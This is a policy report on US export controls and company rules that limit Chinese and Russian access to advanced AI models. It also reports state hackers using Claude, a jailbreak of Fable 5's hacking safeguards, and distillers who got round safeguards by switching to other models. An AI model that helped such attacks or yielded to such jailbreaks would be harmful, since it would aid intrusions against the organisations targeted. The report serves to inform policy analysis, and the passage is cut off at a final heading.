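# US Rivalry with China and Russia over Access to Advanced AI Models, and the Role of the Commerce Department

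## What does it mean to control access to an AI model?

Controls on access to AI models are the laws, government orders and company policies that determine who may use the most capable AI systems, and from which countries. The United States is home to most of those systems, and its rivalry with China and Russia increasingly shapes these controls. The main federal agency involved is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses. Its rules developed around machinery, chemicals and blueprints, and how well they fit an AI model depends on what a foreign user receives.

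A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, makes several. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the entire working model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers learned in training, and its architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine. Anyone who has both can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

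Most users never hold either. They send a prompt, a question or instruction usually written in ordinary words, over the internet to a computer operated by the developer or a cloud company. That computer runs the model and sends back only the answer.

### Four ways to benefit from an American model

The easiest way for a foreign company or government to benefit from an AI model is to use it remotely, like any other customer. Washington can order the developer to refuse certain users, act on a cloud company that offers the model to its own clients, or forbid American firms to deal with the customer. In June 2026, Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched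 the models off for everyone. A developer can cut off remote users at any time, but it is harder to tell which of them are foreign.

A rival developer can also send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, do this to its models. The points of control are the same as for ordinary remote use, but someone has to distinguish a laboratory harvesting answers from a customer with a legitimate need for heavy use. The model's developer is best placed to try, since it can see the questions. Nobody can retrieve the answers once they have been sent, so the government can then only penalise the laboratory.

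Obtaining the weights is more valuable. A developer might send them to a foreign partner, or an intruder or a disloyal employee might steal them. The government can require the developer, or a cloud company storing the weights, to get a licence before sending them to anyone abroad. Licensing doesn't prevent theft, so the main barrier to theft is the developer's own security. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, and BIS exempts published technology and software from its rules, except for some encryption software, according to its *Deemed Export FAQs*. The control on weights that BIS introduced in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered only certain advanced models with closed weights.

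The remaining way is to obtain the American chips needed to build a competing model. A company can buy the chips, and the government can require the seller to have a licence. It can also rent them, using chips in a third country's data centre over the internet. For years the rules did little to restrict renting. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Russia or certain other countries. Chip sellers, as well as data centres, therefore now have a duty to ask who will use the computing power.

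These ways of benefiting overlap. A laboratory that distils an American model still needs chips for training, and stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them. This gives governments some reason to start by controlling chips, which are physical objects sold by a handful of companies. Only ordinary remote customers need no chips of their own, so even strict chip rules don't affect them, because the developer or its cloud company supplies the computing.

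### The vocabulary of export control

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

If a company in Texas ships a server full of chips to a buyer in Germany, that is an *export*, which BIS defines in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing the server's design drawings to Germany would also count. If the German buyer then sells the server to a firm in India, that is a *reexport*, and American rules can still apply even though no American takes part in the sale. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Germany, that is an *in-country transfer*, which BIS defines in *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The server need not move.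 Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that begins renting enough of its existing chips to Chinese companies may need a licence for the change of use alone, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled design documents to a visiting Indian colleague, US law treats this as an export to India, even though nothing has left the United States. This is called a *deemed export*. Permanent residents of the United States, naturalised citizens, and people with refugee or asylum status are exempt. For everyone else, the law treats the export as going to the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from BIS, an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of Britain is treated as British when visiting an American laboratory.

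Many of these transactions need no permission. A *licence requirement* means that the exporter must first apply to BIS, which may approve or refuse. BIS's review policy affects the exporter's chance of approval. In January 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though sellers still needed a licence.

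Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and what for, according to the BIS guide *What is a reexport?*. Items are classified using the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first character gives the broad category, the second the kind of product, and the last three the particular entry. For example, police helmets and shields are 0A979, according to the International Trade Administration, another part of Commerce. An item that is subject to the regulations but has no entry on the list is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

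*End-user* and *end-use controls* can require a licence even for an unlisted item, because of who is buying it or why. A seller can export an ordinary workshop tool to most buyers without a licence, but not to one it knows is building missiles. The November 2026 rule on data centres is an end-use control. Under it, the same chips in the same building may or may not need a licence, depending on whose work they are used for.

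BIS restricts exports to some buyers by name. Its *Entity List* names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to which specified exports need a licence, and BIS sets the terms for each name separately. In an example from BIS's FAQs, an American firm wants to bring an Indian engineer into a training programme while the engineer is on sabbatical from a listed organisation in India. The firm needs a licence even though the technology could otherwise go to India without one, because BIS regards telling the engineer as telling the employer. If the engineer had left that employer for good, only the normal rules for India would apply. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to extend the restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, including subsidiaries, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) puts that rule on hold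 until January 10, 2027.

Other rules depend on the country. *Country Group D:5* is the set of countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists China and Russia in it, along with Iran, North Korea, Belarus and others. Membership follows the State Department's embargoes and can change, as it did when BIS (2026) removed Cambodia in February 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes guidance of May 31, 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covers the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in these countries. A Beijing company's German subsidiary is therefore subject to the same licence requirement as its head office.

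All of this is public, but BIS can also send a company a confidential *is-informed letter*, which tells it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The law firm Steptoe notes in *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting Diversion Risks* that each letter specifies what it covers, how BIS will review applications and how to submit one, and that BIS treats ignoring the letter like any other breach of a licence requirement. The items may have been free of controls until the letter came. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before its October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter.

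### Why a file fits better than an answer

Most of these terms describe one party handing something to another. A file of model weights fits that description closely enough, since a sender transfers it and the recipient gains the model. Sending the file to Shanghai looks like a straightforward export. Letting a foreign engineer in California work directly with it looks like a deemed export, and Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

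Even so, the rules do not fit model weights perfectly. The 2025 rule added an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, to the control list, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the entry in November 2026. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. Weights are a file of numbers that no human can read, so it is not obvious whether the deemed-export rule covers them.

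When a customer uses an AI model over the internet, it is unclear what has been handed over. The model stays where it is, and the customer receives text, which may be mundane. Under BIS's definition in *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), inspecting an item releases technology or source code only if the inspection "reveals" it, and a person chatting with a model sees neither the weights nor the code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long held that offering software for download abroad was an export, but that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Commerce's order to Anthropic treated access itself as needing an export licence, and lawyers dispute whether the department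 had the power to do so.

Weights and remote access also differ in what a government can do later. It can stop a file of weights only before a copy leaves the country, and it cannot undo a mistake. With remote access, it can impose a ban at any time while the service is running and relax it later. Two weeks after the June order, for example, Commerce let a group of trusted partners use one of the two models again.

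### Three people and one model

A Chinese citizen working in California, a firm in Shanghai and a firm in Toronto might each want to send prompts to a model that runs on its developer's servers in the United States. A lawyer advising the developer would ask different questions about each of them.

The lawyer would first ask whether the person in California has a green card or protection as a refugee. If not, the lawyer would ask whether Chinese citizenship is the person's most recent, or whether the person has since become a permanent resident of another country. The lawyer would then ask whether reading the model's replies on a screen reveals technology or source code and, if it does, whether the same technology would need a licence to go to China. The lawyer would also ask who the employer is and whether it is on the Entity List. If the employer is the model's developer, the lawyer would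 need to know whether the job involves handling the weights.

The Shanghai firm is outside the country, so the lawyer would ask about ordinary exports. When a reply arrives in Shanghai, has anything left the United States, and if so, is it the model or only text? Could the text contain technology on the control list? Is the firm, or a company that owns it, on the Entity List? Does the firm work for Chinese military intelligence, or does the developer have reason to suspect that it does? What if the firm asked for a copy of the weights, or rented chips in a third country to train its own model?

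The Toronto firm looks like the easy case, but the lawyer would still have to check who owns it and, if it also wants advanced chips, where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The lawyer would also need to know whether the firm employs people from third countries, because sharing controlled technology with them in Toronto would count as a reexport to those countries, and whether it will pass its access on to clients elsewhere. The last check is whether Commerce has sent the developer a letter that covers every foreign person, including Canadians, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

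## Can people in China and Russia use American AI models?

People in mainland China and Russia cannot openly sign up for the leading closed American models, in most cases because of the developer's own policy. American law also restricts certain online services and software for Russia, and advanced chips for both countries. Some users get access anyway, and anyone can download an American open-weight model.

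### Bans by location

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists the places where it offers its API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to its models. The list, *Supported countries and territories*, includes Taiwan, Singapore and Russia's neighbours Kazakhstan and Georgia, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may suspend anyone who uses its services from an unlisted country or offers access there. Customers who signed up elsewhere may have trouble logging in while travelling in one.

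Google omits the same three places from its list of where developers can use its models through the Gemini API. It suggests that people in unlisted places try Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so they may still be able to use the models. This seems to be true in Hong Kong, since Google told the Financial Times in July 2026 that its AI products were available there.

Anthropic restricts access to its models based on a customer's ownership as well as its location. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that China is on Anthropic's list of unsupported regions, and The Decoder also names Russia, Iran and North Korea. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get around the ban by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company whose ownership puts it under control from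 an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies with headquarters in those regions.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their staff don't want to. It also feared that they would use Claude to improve competing models, such as by distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) said this policy was the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI already refused customers located there, so Anthropic was first only in applying an ownership test.

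### One subsidiary, three answers

Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore, and local investors own the rest. Anthropic supports access from Singapore, but it would still refuse the firm because a Chinese company owns more than half of it. Indirect ownership also counts, so Anthropic would refuse the firm even if the Hangzhou company held its stake through a wholly owned holding company.

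If the Hangzhou company cut its stake to 45 per cent, the Singapore firm would pass the percentage test. Anthropic could still refuse the firm if that stake carried control, such as through extra voting rights, because majority ownership is only one example of the control that the rule forbids. The rule is less clear when ownership runs through a longer chain of companies. If the Hangzhou company owns 70 per cent of a holding company that owns 70 per cent of the Singapore firm, its share of the firm is 49 per cent, but it controls both. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for calculating indirect ownership, though its wording about control suggests that Anthropic would refuse the firm.

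OpenAI and Google both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were still legal, as Constantin (2026) stresses in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. The 1260H list does not bar American companies from selling AI services to the firms on it, and US export controls contained no general ban on supplying AI models to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

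OpenAI said that it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them for misuse, and that nationality alone should not decide access. In June 2026 this monitoring led OpenAI to cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and inform the US authorities, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google said its terms of use forbid distillation, and conceded that geographic restrictions are easy to evade.

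### Clouds, resellers and identity checks

Many businesses use a model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which deals with the customer itself. Anthropic's ownership rule also applies to these customers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The rule is harder to enforce on them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes reports that the Chinese companies Ant and ByteDance had reached Claude indirectly, including through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Resellers and proxy accounts also serve users whom the developers would turn away.

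Anthropic responded in July 2026 by increasing detection and closing more accounts. It had begun checking some users' identities in April, and may ask for a government ID and a selfie. In November, EconoTimes collected conflicting reports from people who had shown Chinese passports. Some lost access, in two cases after a review had first accepted them, while others kept using Claude. As EconoTimes describes it, the policy depends on residence and ownership, so it could allow a Chinese citizen living in Canada, for example. Anthropic had not published the total number of checks or closures, so outsiders cannot tell how often it blocks people its rules allow.

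### Beijing's own barriers

Even if the American companies dropped their bans, they would still have to comply with Chinese regulations to offer their models in China. The Chinese government's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. Providers must follow Chinese content rules. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is to have it blocked or otherwise dealt with.

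The measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. Anthropic's policy is therefore more likely than these measures to stop a Chinese manufacturer from providing Claude to its own engineers, though other Chinese rules, such as those on sending data abroad, could also be an obstacle.

Chinese developers have benefited from the lack of American competition in China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says the absence of ChatGPT spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. It is hard to say how much of this is due to OpenAI's refusal to sell and how much to Beijing's rules.

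### What US law forbids for Russia

Russia faces the same company bans, and two sets of American rules on top of them. The first comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury Department's sanctions office. Since September 12, 2024, OFAC has prohibited Americans anywhere, and anyone supplying from the United States, from providing certain services to any person located in Russia:

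- IT consultancy and design services, whatever software they concern
- IT support and cloud-based services, but only for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software

OFAC (2024) defines cloud-based services to include software provided over the internet, which is how most customers use AI models. The ban exempts services to Russian entities that Americans own or control and, as JD Supra notes, services for any software that could go to Russia without an export licence.

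That last exception makes the Treasury ban depend partly on Commerce's rules. Since September 16, 2024, BIS has required a licence to send twelve types of otherwise uncontrolled software to Russia or Belarus. They include programs for managing customers, supply chains and projects, and for designing and manufacturing products. The requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Companies that work only in farming or medicine are exempt. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, BIS wanted to make it harder for the Russian and Belarusian arms industries to use modern software.

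Neither agency's list mentions general-purpose AI models. If a factory in Perm wanted an online design program with a built-in AI assistant, the rules would very likely bar an American company from supplying it. They would probably also bar an American consultant from designing an AI system for the factory. But none of these rules appears to forbid selling the factory a chatbot just to draft its letters. Other restrictions might, for instance if the factory were on a sanctions list or worked for Russian military intelligence.

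Treasury's Russia sanctions cover some kinds of cloud services that BIS has traditionally not regulated, as Harvard Law Review points out. If Washington wanted to ban all Russians from using American chatbots, sanctions might seem a more natural tool than export controls, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials," and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

### What Russia uses instead

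Russia has several large language models of its own. The best known are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. Most of them draw heavily on Chinese models, as Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) explain in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say the architecture is modelled on DeepSeek's. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of a model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The bank T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also build their models on Qwen.

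These Russian models do not appear on international leaderboards and rank well outside the top ten on Russian-language ones, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets. However, CNews' *Ограничение данных для российских моделей приведет к потере их конкурентного преимущества* (2026), a report connected with ITMO University in St Petersburg, found that Russian models did better than foreign ones on certain tasks that depend on knowledge. That advantage could matter a lot to a Russian customer without making the models competitive in general.

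Russia is also weak in computing power. American export controls bar the sale of advanced Western AI chips to Russia, and Russian-designed chips are years away. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe Russia as using a mixture of Chinese chips, Western chips bought by Russian companies before the controls, and others smuggled in through third countries.

Usage figures from Russian cloud companies give a better idea of what businesses choose. They count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Customers of Yandex AI Studio, Yandex's platform for businesses, used 597 billion tokens in the first half of 2026, 18 times as many as a year earlier, according to Sputnik's *媒体：俄罗斯企业加大对中国大语言模型的使用* (2026), a Russian state media report based on the newspaper Kommersant. They divided as follows:

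| Model family | Developer's country | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | Russia | 54% |
| Qwen | China | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS | United States | 7.5% |

Yandex's own models accounted for more than half of the use on its platform, where they would be expected to do well. Even this share overstates Russia's independence if many of those tokens came from models built on Qwen. MTS's cloud business said its customers used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the same six months, 11 times the figure for all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The separate figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi add up to about 434 billion, so they should be treated as approximate.

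GPT-OSS is a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, which refuses Russian customers. The models accounted for about 45 billion tokens in six months on this platform alone. Yandex can run them itself, so OpenAI cannot deny anyone access to them. Open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed models, though, and some Russian companies pay intermediaries for access to the closed ones.

Lenta.ru's *В России возник бизнес по серой продаже китайских прокси* (2026) reports that about 50 sole traders were reselling access to foreign models by the end of the summer. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) puts spending on such services at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, in a market that barely existed at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from GPTunneL, which sells access to foreign chatbots and so has an interest in the subject. If it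 is about right, the trade is growing quickly but still small for a country of Russia's size.

Moscow has not tried to stop all use of foreign models. A law that took effect on September 1, 2026 offers state support to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, which must come from Russian companies and process queries in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Officials had considered requiring a wider range of users to adopt such models. The final version left most businesses free to choose, according to *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026) in the newspaper Izvestia. Foreign models already used in sensitive sectors may stay until 2032 if their data remain in Russia. The government can still decide where only Russian models are acceptable, a power described in Interfax's report on the bill, *Правительство определит случаи обязательного применения только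 российских моделей ИИ* (2026).

The condition on data favours open-weight models, which a company can run inside Russia, over American services hosted abroad. The Valdai Club, a Russian think tank with close ties to the government, makes a similar point in a report summarised in Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026). The club also argues that Russia, which is chronically short of computing power, could learn from China's experience of running AI on a mixture of chips, and that Russian developers could help Chinese products enter other former Soviet markets. These are proposals, and the evidence that the two countries develop models together is much weaker than the evidence that Russians download models published by Chinese companies.

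### How different are the two cases?

A common contrast is that China has strong developers and faces mainly company bans and chip controls, while Russia depends on other countries' models and faces broad sanctions. The evidence supports the part about developers. *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (The Business Times, July 2026) reported that new models from the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot AI rivalled American ones. No Russian developer has produced a comparable model, and several build theirs from the weights of Chinese models.

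The part about sanctions needs more care. Washington does restrict far more trade with Russia than with China, but for ordinary use of a chatbot the two countries are in much the same position:

| Restriction | China | Russia | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's country lists | Yes | Yes | Company choice |
| Anthropic's location and ownership rules | Yes | Yes | Company choice |
| Treasury ban on IT consultancy and some cloud services | No | Yes | US law |
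| BIS licences for twelve types of business and engineering software | No | Yes | US law |
| BIS licences for advanced chips | Yes | Yes | US law |

Companies' decisions about access depend partly on the law. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" for its regional bans, and a developer that sells to Russia has to check each customer against the sanctions lists, which may cost more than the sales are worth. The US government can also make a company's policy legally binding at short notice, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Without such an order, a developer could loosen its own rules, as OpenAI and Google already do for the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

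Russian companies also depend on Chinese developers. They can keep running the models they have already downloaded as long as they have the chips, but they have no control over whether Alibaba or DeepSeek will publish new ones.

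## What do US officials fear China and Russia would do with them?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearest official answer in a June 12, 2026 letter to Anthropic that barred foreigners from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them, according to Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). White House officials have talked more about hacking, while warnings about propaganda and surveillance come mostly from the developers. Much of the policy is also driven by a wish to stay ahead of China.

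Most of the public evidence also comes from the developers, who can see what their customers ask for. They choose which cases to publish, and each knows little about misuse of its competitors' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents notable cases, not typical ones. The cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reported only one misuse of a Fable or Mythos model, a case of distillation. The public evidence therefore mostly shows what Chinese and Russian users did with weaker models than the ones Commerce restricted.

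### Hacking with ordinary models

In 2025, AI developers mostly described hackers using AI to do familiar work faster. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI removed accounts tied to two Chinese groups, APT5 and APT15, which had used ChatGPT to research American satellite technology and refine scripts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reported that OpenAI said in October that most bad actors were adding AI to old methods and not gaining new offensive abilities.

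That description is harder to apply to a case that Anthropic detected in September and made public in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

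That percentage measures labour, not how many of the break-ins would have failed without Claude. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools, and people had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Claude probably helped mainly by increasing the scale of the attacks.

The best-documented Russian case, in Anthropic's 2026 report, involves hackers who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described one of the hackers' methods in July 2026.

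The Russian group used AI at every stage. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to detect a tool, because the attacker has to build another. Anthropic argues that automation can eliminate that delay, "at least in theory".

Google's findings about its Gemini models are more modest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws on Gemini activity and investigations of break-ins, describes two Chinese groups. UNC2814 looked for flaws in routers and other devices, and APT27 sped up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding the source of attacks. Suspected Russian hackers attacked Ukrainian organisations with programs padded with AI-written decoy code, including one that contained 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.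 Google does not link that code to a particular model.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is involved. Anthropic traced an operation against about 50 organisations to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not attribute it to the Chinese state. It also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, which makes it harder to restrict only state hackers.

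### What changed with Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws, including zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser.

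An attacker who finds a flaw still has a lot of skilled work to do. The flaw may only crash a program, and even one that lets the attacker in may lead to nothing valuable. Someone has to turn it into a working exploit and often combine it with others. Mythos Preview could do all of this, which was what most worried Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. A shortage of people with these skills had limited how many intrusions even a government could run at once. A model could ease that shortage for anyone with access, while defenders would still have to test and install every repair.

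Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start through *Project Glasswing*, which let companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, along with more than 40 other organisations, use Mythos to secure their own software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said the model had already found thousands of zero-days. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic also feared Mythos would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

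Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "a step up over previous frontier models". The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later tested a newer version on two simulated attacks on company networks. The model completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10.

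These results do not show that Mythos could break into a well-run ministry or bank. AISI explains that the simulated networks were small and undefended, and that the model started with access to them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. But AI's hacking ability was growing fast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, and by February AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that.

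In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. The company could no longer choose every user, so keeping the model's hacking ability from Chinese and Russian hackers depended partly on those safeguards. Then a tester reported a jailbreak, a way around them, which led to Lutnick's letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the facts "murky".

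### Substitutes, and the cost to defenders

Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's tests partly support them. Each model had only ten attempts, so chance could explain the difference between six successes and three, although only Mythos Preview finished the harder simulation. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

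CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* goes further, saying the private-sector reports behind the June decision described abilities already available in open-source, Chinese and older commercial models. If so, the jailbreak was a poor reason for an emergency order. Mythos itself could still be harmful, since finding minor flaws is much easier than building a complete attack.

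According to Anthropic's 2026 report, staff at Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities. When the safeguards got in the way, they switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which they thought had weaker protection. The safeguards slowed them without any licence requirement, but restricting one model did little while others remained available.

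The June order also took tools away from defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, doubted that "whatever small hiccup we cause for our adversaries" justified the harm to law-abiding defenders. Companies in the group Daniel now runs had seen attackers work faster and on a slightly larger scale, but not the expected flood of attacks.

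Will Loucks, an intelligence official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, argues that faster and more numerous attacks can be dangerous even if attackers become no more skilled, because defenders have to sort through alerts more quickly. The documented cases support him, but they also show that ordinary models provide much of the extra speed, so his argument does not by itself show that Mythos poses a distinct danger. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer blocks on hacking work (Anthropic, 2026).

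### Military and intelligence work

Lutnick's letter warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's 2026 report contains five cases of Chinese and Russian users doing military work with Claude:

| User's location | Purpose | Link to the state |
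|---|---|---|
| China | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan as its default scenario | Linked to research institutes, including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences |
| China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Probably a defence manufacturer hoping to supply the navy |
| China | Briefings on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Self-described defence intelligence writer |
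| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Freelancers who claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify |
| Russia | Buying goods with military uses through third countries | Self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |

The Chinese defence writer comes closest to Lutnick's description. The others look more like arms research and purchasing, which a government has good reason to worry about but are not usually called military intelligence.

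Anthropic found the three weapons projects through internal investigations. It says the people developing weapons already had expertise and hardware, and Claude mainly saved them time on programming and paperwork. The Russian drone team had loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no use in combat. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

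Even if the fear is justified, it concerns a few countries, while the June order covered all foreigners. The best argument for such a broad order is the risk of diversion. Moonshot AI reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so blocking only Chinese addresses would have missed them. But users in China can also appear to be American, as one Chinese studio that ran dating apps full of AI personas did by sending its requests through a server in the United States. A ban on foreigners would not stop such a user unless the developer also checked the identities of its American customers. A developer that checked every customer's identity could keep out users from the few countries of concern without also excluding Canadians and Japanese.

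### Surveillance and propaganda

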